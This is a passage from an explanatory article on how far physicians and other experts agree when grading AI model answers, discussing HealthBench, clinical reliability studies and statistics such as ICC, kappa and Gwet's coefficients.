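On this estimate, about a quarter of the residual is real variation in quality. The calculation treats every case as having two graders, as 94.1% do, and assumes that all physicians apply a given criterion equally strictly. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for physicians who are strict on particular criteria, the criterion's share of the variance halved. If the other half, about 8% of the variance, belongs to the new term, then strictness on particular criteria accounts for about three times as much variance as general leniency, and real variation in quality makes up over a third of the residual.

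The 38% is also the reliability of a single physician's judgment, close to the kappa of roughly 0.36 calculated earlier, so it is the right figure to compare with other studies' ICCs. The ICC between clinicians in MedHELM was 0.43, which suggests that physicians agreed about equally well in the two projects. Borgohain and Mariathas instead compare the 0.43 with their 2.4% and call it substantially higher. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 2.4% is the raters' share of the variance, for which a low value is good, and an ICC is the items' share, for which the reverse is true.

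Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare disagreement across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
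| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of disagreement on questions with a given type of uncertainty to the odds on questions with none. Physicians disagree much more often when facts are missing or the wording is ambiguous. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference to how often they disagreed. Physicians can apparently agree that the evidence is unsettled and on whether an answer handles this well.

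This result may apply only to HealthBench's cluster of cases on hedging. The three groups together have a disagreement rate of 19.2%, the same rate Borgohain and Mariathas report for that cluster, so the labelled cases probably all come from it. Questions with missing information may also have been graded on different criteria, such as whether the model asked for the missing facts. The comparison doesn't adjust for how many of the answers were borderline, which also affects disagreement.

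### Doctors also disagree about patients

Doctors disagree in ordinary practice too. In the early 2010s, 115 pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies, using one slide per case and without being given standard definitions. Their diagnoses matched the consensus of three experts 75.3% of the time. They matched it 96% of the time for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Experience helped somewhat. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the experts 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary from a US government patient-safety site, notes that the researchers deliberately chose difficult specimens, which may have exaggerated the error rate.

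Forty-nine pathologists later read their slides again, at least nine months after the first reading.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

The pathologists disagreed with their own earlier readings nearly as often as they disagreed with each other. For atypia, 47% of second readings differed from the same pathologist's first, compared with a 57% disagreement rate between pathologists. Across the four diagnoses, individual pathologists' inconsistency alone would produce roughly 70% to 80% of the disagreement between pathologists.

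No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody knows whether this holds for AI answers. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians' inconsistency with themselves could account for 20% to 40% of their residual. If the physicians were as inconsistent as these pathologists, that share would be more than half. The biopsy figures show that a large residual needn't mean that experts hold different opinions, although reading a slide is a different task from judging a paragraph.

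*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) tested the fifth edition of the American psychiatric diagnostic manual at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods. Across 23 diagnoses, kappa was at least 0.60 for five, between 0.40 and 0.59 for nine, and below 0.40 for the other nine. It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression.

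The researchers attribute the low kappa for depression partly to overlapping diagnoses. One clinician may diagnose post-traumatic stress along with depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to the trauma. Clinicians who differ in this way will have a high kappa for post-traumatic stress and a low one for the other diagnoses. A grading criterion with unclear boundaries can cause similar disagreement. Agreement also differed by site. For borderline personality disorder, kappa was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston.

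A single HealthBench judgment has a reliability of about 0.38, which falls between these psychiatrists' agreement on depression and on post-traumatic stress. The comparison favors the HealthBench physicians, though, because they all read the same text, while two clinicians who interview a patient on different days may hear different things.

### When the correct diagnosis is fixed

Agreement can be much higher when graders have an answer key. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 30 cases based on real patients, in English and Polish. Two physicians independently scored each of the 360 responses out of 24, using a sheet for each case that listed the plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the tests needed, the final diagnosis and whether the patient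 should go to hospital.

The ICC for the total score was 0.972 for one physician and 0.986 for the mean of two. For the hospital decision, kappa was 0.980. The physicians gave identical totals to 235 of the 360 responses, and most of the other totals differed by one or two points. The ICC is high partly because the chosen models scored so differently, with GPT-5 averaging about 19 points and the Polish model Bielik about 11. But the many identical totals on a 24-point scale show that the physicians' grades were also close.

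Two physicians drafted the key and an experienced family doctor checked it. They had already decided which diagnoses were plausible and which tests were sufficient, which settled most of the questions on which graders might have disagreed. Another team might have decided differently, and the ICC of 0.972 does not measure that possibility.

Agreement can vary even among diagnostic cases. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time on cases from a hospital emergency department and 77% of the time on the NEJM Healer diagnostic cases.

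### Adding the missing context

The HealthBench results suggest that clearer questions would reduce disagreement. If physicians disagreed on the 3,420 cases with missing or ambiguous information only as often as they did on cases without uncertainty, the disagreement rate across all labelled cases would fall by nearly a third, from 19.2% to about 13%. Borgohain and Mariathas are less optimistic, because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. But that figure measures how well the labels predict whether physicians will disagree on an individual case, and a factor that predicts individual cases poorly can still be responsible for a substantial part of the total disagreement.

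A second comparison used 3,230 cases that physicians had labelled for whether the conversation gave enough context. The disagreement rate was 35.3% without enough context and 25.8% with it. Even 25.8% is above the HealthBench average, so adding context would still leave plenty of disagreement. Both comparisons are observational. Stronger evidence would come from rewriting the same questions with the missing facts included and having new physicians grade the answers.

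Real patients also leave things out, and a good answer may need to ask about them. A test with only complete questions can't measure whether a model does this. Researchers can instead leave the question incomplete and tell the graders how a good answer should deal with the missing fact.

### Training the raters

In training, raters usually grade a few practice answers, compare results and discuss how to interpret the criteria. *K-Bench* (2026) tests how language models handle high-risk mental health conversations. Before the main grading, clinicians discussed the criteria and independently rated five practice transcripts. In *ADAPTS* (2026), clinicians rated psychiatric interviews on the Hamilton scales, which measure symptom severity. They had to reach an ICC of at least 0.8 before data collection began, and then attended weekly sessions to keep their standards from drifting. Neither account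 shows how much the training improved agreement.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports how reviewers' agreement with an expert reference changed over two rounds, in which they coded counselling prompts and the responses of five language models. Agreement rose by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points, with a mean of 4.6. In the second round it averaged 78.8%, and pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 75.6% of the time. Average kappas were 0.65 for the users' messages and 0.67 for the models' responses.

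These gains are modest, and no untrained group repeated the task, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. The final figures also cover only the six reviewers the researchers kept from a panel of seven. If they dropped the one who agreed least with the others, that would have raised the averages too. Expert calibration and reviewer training took 55 of the project's 218 hours of human work and about $4,000 of its $10,528 human evaluation budget.

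How much training can reduce disagreement depends on the cause. In HealthBench, general leniency accounts for so little of the variance that making every physician equally strict would hardly change the disagreement rate. Practice with particular criteria might help more, because physicians seem to differ more in how strictly they apply individual criteria. When a question leaves out a fact, training can give physicians a common rule for handling the gap, though it can't supply the fact.

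Trained raters may also agree because they have learned the trainer's interpretation of the criteria. In *K-Bench*, the principal investigator and a research associate rated the practice transcripts alongside the six clinicians, later resolved the clinicians' disagreements, and checked the final reference labels. High agreement on such a panel shows that clinicians can learn to apply the criteria consistently, but not that clinicians elsewhere would read them the same way.

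### Grading sentences or whole answers

A long answer can contain nine correct sentences and one wrong one, and physicians may disagree about how much the wrong one matters. Bologna and colleagues tested whether grading each sentence separately, which avoids that problem, improves agreement. They took 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app and collected three answers to each, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians graded each of the 300 answers, and every physician alternated between blocks of whole-answer and sentence-level grading. For the sentence-level grades, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, each in the context of the whole answer.

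The physicians used a five-point scale, which Bologna and colleagues reduced to three levels. They also combined the sentence grades into a yes-or-no verdict for each answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories.

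| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentences, three levels | Sentences, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend grading individual sentences for correctness and whole answers for relevance. A physician can check a factual claim on its own, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer. Neither method produced good agreement on risk communication, which the researchers suggest is hard to judge because graders have to notice what an answer leaves out.

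The physician graders clearly agreed that nearly all the answers were correct, but the figures don't show that they agreed on which answers contained the errors. For yes-or-no verdicts, Randolph's kappa is the same as PABAK, so the 0.88 for correctness means 94% raw agreement. Under sentence grading, the average correctness scores were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians. If those averages are the shares of answers judged correct, raters who said "correct" at those rates without reading anything would also agree about 94% of the time, and a kappa that took those rates into account would be close to 0.

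The grading method also changed the scores. The physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graders judged each answer as a whole and 0.99 when graders judged each sentence separately. These answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders of whole answers mistook length for quality. But graders who judge sentences separately may miss a contradiction between two sentences.

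Grading sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for grading whole answers. Grading only three sentences cut the time to roughly that of whole-answer grading, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences. Physicians rated their confidence at about 3.4 out of 5 with both methods, although they agreed far less on relevance with one method than with the other.

A coarser scale can also raise agreement without changing how raters behave. The three invented physicians gave identical scores in 44% of pairs. If 4 and 5 count as acceptable and lower scores as unacceptable, the same scores match in 78% of pairs. But Fleiss' kappa for these verdicts is only 0.20, about the same as Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 on the full scale. Merging categories makes sense when nobody will act on the difference between a 4 and a 5, but it doesn't help graders tell good answers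 from bad ones.

Researchers sometimes drop an unreliable criterion. *TherapyGym* (2026) rates therapy chatbots on a scale for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Two annotators rated 20% of the conversations, and the researchers removed two criteria for which correlation or agreement was 0.35 or less. One of them was the application of CBT techniques. The remaining scores are more reliable but no longer cover a central part of the therapy.

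### Discussion and adjudication

When experts disagree, researchers often need a single final label. They may ask the raters to discuss the answer until they agree, or ask another expert to decide, which is called adjudication. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The haematologist also classified each disagreement by whether the answers were equivalent, contained a mistake too small to affect care, or would have led to different treatment. These categories are useful because a raw disagreement rate counts a difference in wording the same as a difference in treatment.

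Adjudication works best when there is a fact to establish. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) uses AI-written clinical notes as an example. A note either preserves an instruction to seek emergency care or it doesn't, so if two clinicians disagree about this, one of them must be wrong. But clinicians can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough, and the paper recommends keeping their disagreement as information. An adjudicator who picks one view in such a case replaces a real division of opinion with one person's judgment.

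The adjudication procedure matters too. The haematologist saw both annotators' answers side by side, which may have made it harder to reach an independent view. In *ADAPTS*, a senior clinician re-rated recordings with large discrepancies without seeing the earlier scores. Adjudicators usually see only the disputed items, so if both annotators of the myeloma records made the same mistake, their shared answer became the reference without further review.

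Some studies report agreement after discussion as if it were evidence of reliability. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, had three clinicians rate 12 AI-written texts with DISCERN, a 16-item questionnaire on the quality of health information. The ICC for total scores was 0.87 before discussion, and afterwards the clinicians "achieved 100% agreement" on every item. Miao and colleagues report that discussion settled 14 discrepancies among 192 item scores, and that the study used the majority view when the clinicians couldn't agree.

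The 100% agreement follows from the procedure. Once three raters adopt a common score, any coefficient that can be calculated will equal 1, even if they chose their original scores at random. Reliability coefficients estimate how far another rater's score would probably differ, so they need scores that the raters gave independently. The 100% also doesn't show that all three clinicians were persuaded, because a majority vote leaves the outvoted clinician's opinion unchanged.

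The ICC of 0.87 is therefore the figure to use, although Miao and colleagues don't specify whether it describes one clinician or the mean of three. If it describes the mean, the Spearman-Brown inverse gives 0.69 for one clinician. The count of 14 discrepancies is hard to reconcile with the kappas, because 14 discrepancies across 16 items would leave at least two items with perfect agreement, yet the highest kappa for any item is 0.82. The count may include only the larger differences.

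Discussion can still improve the final scores, for instance when one clinician points out an error that the others missed. To find out how reliable such scores are, researchers would need a second panel to discuss the same answers separately, and would then compare the two sets of consensus scores. The breast biopsies offer a partial test of this kind. The three experts independently agreed on 75% of the 240 cases and settled the rest in meetings. In 17 of the cases they settled this way, their consensus differed from the diagnosis that the 115 practising pathologists gave most often.

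## Why agreement changes with the quality of the model being graded

Training raters and clarifying criteria can affect agreement by changing how physicians score. An agreement coefficient can also change when physicians grade as before but a different model wrote the answers. In the invented example, making two of the answers bad was enough to raise the ICC. As models improve, bad answers become rarer and the ICC tends to fall.

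### The same errors over a narrower range

Suppose that a panel's errors have a variance of 0.36, so that one physician's score is typically off by 0.6 points. The panel grades a model whose answers range from poor to excellent, with a variance in true quality of 0.81. The single-rater ICC is

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.36) = 0.69

The same physicians then grade a better model. Its answers are uniformly good, and the variance in their true quality is only 0.09:

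0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.20

On Koo and Li's scale, agreement has dropped from moderate to poor, even though the physicians differ by exactly as much as before. This effect is called range restriction. For both models, the gap between two physicians' scores for the same answer has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.36), or 0.85 points, and the SEM is 0.6 points.

The lower ICC correctly reflects that one physician's score is a poor guide to which of the new model's answers are better than the others. Averaging the scores of nine physicians would bring the coefficient back to 0.69, because 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36/9) = 0.69. It would be a mistake to conclude from the lower ICC that the physicians had become worse graders or that the new answers were more controversial.

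If the size of the errors stays the same, a reader can predict the new ICC from the standard deviations (SD) of the two sets of scores:

new ICC = 1 − (1 − old ICC) × (old SD)² / (new SD)²

Here the total variances are 1.17 and 0.45, so the formula predicts an ICC of 1 − 0.31 × 1.17/0.45, or 0.20. An observed ICC far from the prediction suggests that the size of the raters' errors changed, growing if the ICC is lower than predicted and shrinking if it is higher.

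In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, four psychology students rated how 15 models replied to the same 30 daily messages. The main scale ran from 1, for naive engagement with the user's beliefs, to 4, for a stable clinical view of the user's condition. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for all the replies together, but by model it ranged from 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to below zero for DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores covered the whole scale because it started naively, first described the problem in clinical terms on day 6 and spent 22 days at stage 4. The four models with negative alphas had a median score of 1 on every day. The researchers attribute the negative values to the near absence of real variation, and note that the raters agreed most about these four models.

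Near-perfect agreement can produce a negative alpha. Suppose four raters each score the same 30 days, giving a 1 on 29 days and a 2 on the other, and no two raters choose the same day for the 2. Then 93% of the pairs of scores match. The disagreement within days, Dₒ, is 0.067, and the disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool, Dₑ, is 0.065, so alpha is −0.03. Because the 2s fall on different days, the scores contain no evidence that any day was worse than another.

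The four models with negative alphas were also the worst in the study at recognising the user's condition. Their alphas were low because their ratings were uniform, not because the models were good.

Low coefficients are harder to interpret when a study doesn't report the spread of each model's scores. Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, had seven models explain 23 Japanese pathology reports to a newly arrived junior doctor. Five pathologists and three clinicians rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Kawai and colleagues calculated a separate ICC for each model.

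The highest single-rater ICC for any model was 0.138 among the pathologists, for MedGemma, and 0.226 among the clinicians, for a version of Qwen3-Next. The highest average-rater ICCs were much closer, at 0.444 and 0.466, because the pathologists' value averages five raters and the clinicians' averages three.

Only a quarter to a third of the ratings were 4 or 5, so scores clustering at the top of the scale can't explain these low values. Kawai and colleagues attribute them to large differences in raters' medical judgment and taste. That may be right, but the ICC would also be low if the explanations were all similarly mediocre. Deciding between the two would require knowing how far apart the raters' scores were for the same explanation.

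### How adding a weak model raises the coefficient

Most studies calculate one ICC for all their models together, so differences between the models count as differences between items. For two models with equal numbers of answers, the variance in quality across the pooled answers is the average of the two models' variances plus a quarter of the squared gap between their mean scores. With the error variance still at 0.36, the two models from the example give these results.

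| Answers graded | Variance in true quality | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, uneven model | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Strong, uniform model | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Both, with means 1.2 points apart | 0.45 + 0.36 = 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Both, with means 2 points apart | 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45 | 0.80 |

Pooling two models can produce a respectable ICC even when each model's own ICC is poor. If both models were as uniform as the strong one, with an ICC of 0.20 each, and their means were 1.5 points apart, the pooled ICC would be 0.64. The physicians would be good at telling the two models apart but not at telling either model's better answers from its worse ones. A research team could therefore raise its reported reliability by including an obsolete model.

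*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the mix of answers can affect agreement. Sixteen language models wrote up 60 real outpatient cases. Sixty physicians each wrote up six of the same cases, so every case had six physicians' reports. Five senior specialists scored all the reports from 1 to 5 on nine aspects without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives ICC(2,k) for the specialists' mean score on some of these aspects.

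| Aspect | All reports | AI reports | Physicians' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.940 | 0.957 | 0.824 |
| Treatment principle | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.712 |
| Herbal ingredients | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.667 |
| Dosage | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.897 |
| Instructions for use | 0.748 | 0.645 | 0.643 |

The specialists rated AI reports clearly more reliably than physicians' reports on most aspects. For ingredients, the Spearman-Brown inverse puts the reliability of a single specialist's ratings at 0.66 for AI reports and 0.29 for physicians' reports.

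The most likely reason is that the AI reports varied more in quality, and specialists can agree that a very poor report is bad without sharing a precise standard. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, outscored the average physician on 58 of the 60 cases. At the other extreme, BianCang, a model built for traditional Chinese medicine, gave the same diagnosis in 42 of its 60 reports, including those on a kidney patient and a woman with metastatic breast cancer. Another specialised model, HuatuoGPT-2, diagnosed acute hepatitis with jaundice in 17 cases and migraine in 13.

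The physicians were a much more uniform group. All were licensed, and they could ask for cases in their own field. Xie and colleagues recruited 67 physicians and kept 60 after checking that their reports were complete and correctly formatted. The higher ICCs for AI reports therefore don't show that specialists find AI writing easier to judge. Comparing how far apart the specialists' scores were for the two kinds of report would test that.

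Scores for the instructions for use, which tell patients how to take the medicine, show the effect of pooling. The ICC was about 0.64 for the AI reports and the physicians' reports separately, but 0.748 for both together. Several models beat the physicians' average by more than a point on this aspect, and pooling added the gap between the groups to the variance between items. The weakest models also did relatively well here, which may be why the AI reports lacked their usual advantage in reliability.

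The delusions study produced a similar increase in agreement by changing what counted as an item. Alpha for individual days was below zero for four of the models, meaning that raters agreed less than chance would predict. But they broadly agreed on the day each model first treated the user's condition as clinical, with a single-rater ICC of 0.84.

### Kappa when almost every answer is correct

Kappa can also change with the quality of the model being graded, even when raw agreement does not. Suppose two physicians mark answers as correct or incorrect, and each is right 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the answers and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% however good the model is.

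Chance agreement does depend on the model. If half the answers are correct, each physician marks half of them as correct, chance agreement is 0.50, and

κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

If 95% are correct, each physician marks 86% as correct (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Chance agreement is then 0.86² + 0.14², or 0.76, and

κ = (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.25

The kappa of 0.612 that Philipp and colleagues found among German physicians depends partly on how many of the graded answers were correct, which is called the prevalence effect.

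Two alternatives to kappa behave differently. PABAK is 0.64 in both cases because it depends only on raw agreement. Kilem Gwet's coefficient (AC1 for unweighted categories, AC2 for weighted ones) rises for the same two physicians as the model improves, because its estimate of chance agreement falls when one category dominates.

| Share of answers that are correct | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 | When one physician marks an answer incorrect, the other does too |
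|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 80% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 65% |
| 95% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 36% |

The last column shows why researchers shouldn't dismiss a low kappa as an artefact. When 95% of answers are correct, only 32% of those that one physician marks incorrect are actually wrong, compared with 90% when half the answers are correct. The physicians are equally accurate in both cases, but with the better model, one physician's "incorrect" is weak evidence of an error. This matters when looking for the few dangerous answers of a good model, and it can't be seen from the raw agreement of 82%.

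Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) give a real example from law in *From Judgments to Issues*. They used a language model to split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law independently rated the results for 28 issues from 1 to 5, and nearly all their scores were 4 or 5.

| Quality rated | Mean scores of the two experts | Exact agreement | Gwet's AC2 | Weighted kappa |
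|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue | 4.75 and 4.32 | 64.3% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Legal language | 4.89 and 4.79 | 89.3% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Form of the summary | 4.86 and 4.93 | 78.6% | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Statement of the outcome | 5.00 and 5.00 | 100% | 1.00 | undefined |

The experts agreed less often on generality than on form, but the kappa for generality was far higher. Piccioli and colleagues call this the kappa paradox, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990, and argue that AC2 reflects the experts' agreement more accurately.

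The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the scores for form. One expert gave a 4 to four of the 28 summaries, and the other gave a 4 to two. All other scores were 5. The experts disagreed on six summaries, so they never marked down the same one.

AC2 was 0.98 because the experts never differed by more than a point and both thought the summaries were very good, while kappa was −0.11 because they judged different summaries to be weaker. Neither coefficient shows whether the experts could have identified the same weaker summaries. If they had assigned their six 4s at random, there would still have been a 73% chance that no summary received a 4 from both. To find out whether experts recognise the same flaws, researchers need a sample with more flawed summaries.

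### The top of the scale

Range restriction leaves the gaps between raters unchanged, but a maximum score can make those gaps look smaller. Suppose each physician forms an impression of an answer with the same typical error as before, 0.6 points, whatever the answer's quality, and rounds it to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. If the answer's true quality is 3, two physicians give it the same score 43% of the time. If its true quality is 5, they match 67% of the time, because an impression of 5.4 or 6 also becomes a 5. For an answer good enough to deserve 5.5 on a longer scale, they match 91% of the time.

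This ceiling effect makes raw agreement and the SEM look better for strong models. In the example, the visible error variance falls from 0.44 for answers of quality 3 to 0.18 for answers of quality 5. The ceiling also compresses the differences between good answers, so the ICC can rise or fall, depending on whether the error variance or those differences shrink more. The bottom of a scale has the same effect, which may have helped the raters in the delusions study agree about the four naive models.

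Radiologists' ratings of sustainability advice show both effects. Palm, Leutz-Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of large language models in decision-making for sustainability in radiology*, asked four chatbots 30 questions on topics such as medical waste and the energy use of scanners. Three senior radiologists rated every answer from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity and ease of implementation. The first three columns of figures come from the study, and the last is an estimate of how often two radiologists scored the same answer differently.

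| Model | Mean score | SD | ICC | Estimated share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.95 | 0.22 | 0.626 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.84 | 0.37 | 0.599 | 11% |
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 3.78 | 0.42 | 0.765 | 8% |
| Gemini Advanced | 3.73 | 0.44 | 0.709 | 11% |

These standard deviations are almost exactly what a mixture of 3s and 4s would produce, so the radiologists were effectively using a two-point scale. With only two values, the mean determines the spread. Ratings for a model with 95% 4s vary far less than ratings for one with 73%, so there are fewer differences between its outputs for the radiologists to agree on.

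The two models with the highest mean scores have the lowest ICCs, as range restriction predicts, but within the top pair and the bottom pair, the higher-scoring model has the higher ICC. With only 30 questions per model, small differences between the ICCs may be due to chance. Claude has a lower ICC than ChatGPT, although the radiologists probably disagreed least about Claude's answers. The shares in the last column assume that each ICC describes a single radiologist's ratings and covers all three criteria. If the ICCs describe the mean of three radiologists' ratings, Claude's share is still the lowest, at 6% compared with 16% to 22% for the others.

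Range restriction alone would have lowered Claude's ICC much further. The prediction formula, applied to ChatGPT's ICC and the two standard deviations, gives 1 − 0.235 × 0.42²/0.22², or 0.14, but the observed ICC was 0.626. The errors that show up in the radiologists' scores must therefore have shrunk too, as they would if the scores were near the top of the scale.

The ICC measures how closely the radiologists agree with one another, not how well a chatbot's answers match any standard. A chatbot can get a high ICC by giving a mix of plainly good and plainly weaker answers. Palm and colleagues nevertheless interpret the ICC as a strength of the chatbot, writing that ChatGPT showed "the highest alignment with expert ratings".

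### Are better answers harder to judge?

Agreement may also be low on strong models because their faults are harder to see. If a weak model recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic, most physicians will notice. A strong model may instead leave out a rare interaction, or recommend a test slightly too early. One physician misses the fault, another notices but doesn't mind, and a third considers it serious. In that case, the physicians actually disagree more about the better model.

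The explanations make different predictions about what happens as answers improve.

| Explanation | Differences in quality between answers | Gaps between raters on the same answer | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range restriction | shrink | stay the same | falls |
| Ceiling effect | look smaller | look smaller | rises or falls |
| Subtler faults | stay the same | grow | falls |

Subtler faults are unlikely to cause a very large fall in the ICC on their own. Suppose the variance in true quality stays at 0.81 and the ICC falls from 0.69 to 0.20 only because judging has become harder. The error variance would have to rise from 0.36 to 3.24, making the total variance 4.05. That is impossible on a 1-to-5 scale, where the variance peaks at 4, when half the scores are 1s and half are 5s. A fall from 0.69 to 0.50 is possible, but the error variance would have to rise to 0.81. The standard deviation of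 the difference between two physicians' scores would then rise from 0.85 to 1.27 points, which would be visible in the raw scores.

These causes can combine. A better model may produce more uniform answers whose remaining faults are subtler, and some of the resulting disagreement would not show in scores near the top of the scale.

### Comparisons with a professional's work

A good test of the subtle-fault explanation needs a measure without a ceiling. Ranking is such a measure, because an expert can prefer one piece of work to another however good both are. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, used expert rankings for 220 tasks. Experts compared unlabelled work by models with that of a human professional in the same occupation, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Human experts agreed with one another 71%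 of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

The 71% covers all the tasks together, so we can't tell from it whether agreement was lower for better models. Even separate figures for each model would be hard to interpret, since agreement can fall just because a better model's work is closer in quality to the human professional's. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's 12.5% of the time and GPT-5's 39.0% of the time. Suppose that each expert perceives the true difference in quality plus a random error, and that these errors vary as much as the true differences do. Ignoring ties, two experts would agree on 84% of the comparisons with GPT-4o and 68% of those with GPT-5, even though their errors were the same size and the faults were no harder to spot.

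In GDPval, chance agreement falls as models improve, because the win rate rises from near zero towards 50%. The opposite happens when physicians mark answers as correct or incorrect, because the share of correct answers rises further above 50%, towards 100%.

GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) also has some evidence about the faults themselves, from other experts who reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. They most often judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker. They considered about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

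Many of these losses were evidently close calls, which fits the subtle-fault explanation. But the review covered only GPT-5, so it doesn't show that a weaker model's losses were clearer. Some of GPT-5's faults were also obvious. Its main weakness was formatting, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares until the researchers changed the prompt. Experts could still disagree about how much an obvious fault like this mattered.

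### The inverted U in HealthBench

HealthBench's physicians judged whether an answer met a single criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by its pass rate, the average share of "met" judgments, and found that disagreement followed an inverted U, higher in the middle than at the ends. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the lowest group, where the pass rate was below 50%, but on only 1.9% where it was above 94%. They conclude that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree about borderline ones.

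Part of the curve follows from the arithmetic, as they acknowledge, because they calculated the pass rate from the same judgments that define disagreement. When two physicians split on a case, one of their two judgments is "not met". If 94% of an answer's judgments are "met", splits can therefore make up at most 12% of its cases. If all are "met", there can be no splits. Even physicians who voted at random would produce an inverted U. If each voted "met" with probability p, two of them would disagree in 2p(1 − p) of cases, which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 4% when p is 0.98.

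To reduce this problem, they repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that left out the case being predicted. Quality then explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%. Most of the apparent relationship was arithmetical, but some of it remained. If every physician were right 90% of the time on every case, two of them would disagree on 18% of cases at any level of quality, and the corrected curve would be flat. It isn't flat, which suggests that borderline cases really are harder to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas warn, however, that the corrected measure still draws on related answers to the same question, so some of the arithmetical effect may remain.

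The evidence that graders agree is also stronger for the best answers than for the worst. The lowest group combines every answer with a pass rate below 50%, and its disagreement rate of 38.5% is well above the overall average of 22.5%. If graders do agree about hopeless answers, this combined rate doesn't show it.

These results count against the simple claim that physicians disagree more as answers get better, since disagreement was lowest for the answers with the highest pass rates. They don't rule out subtle faults, though, because a physician asked only whether an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care has no way to record a questionable dose elsewhere in it. The curve also compares answers rather than models.

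If disagreement peaks when a model is borderline, that would explain why agreement has no fixed relationship with model quality. Disagreement should rise as a model improves from bad to borderline, then fall as it becomes clearly good. The borderline also depends on the task. Physicians might agree that a chatbot meets a HealthBench criterion because it does so easily, but disagree about whether the same chatbot is better than a human professional because the two are almost equally good.

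### Statistics that separate the explanations

Range restriction and harder judging both lower the ICC, so an ICC for each model isn't enough to tell them apart. The most useful addition is the typical gap between two raters' scores for the same answer, calculated separately for each model. The standard deviation of this gap is the SEM multiplied by √2. If a better model has a lower ICC but the same gap, range restriction is the explanation. If the gap is larger, the raters found the better model's answers harder to judge or differed more about what they wanted. A smaller gap is ambiguous, but the share of answers with the top score helps to show whether the scale's upper limit masked disagreement.

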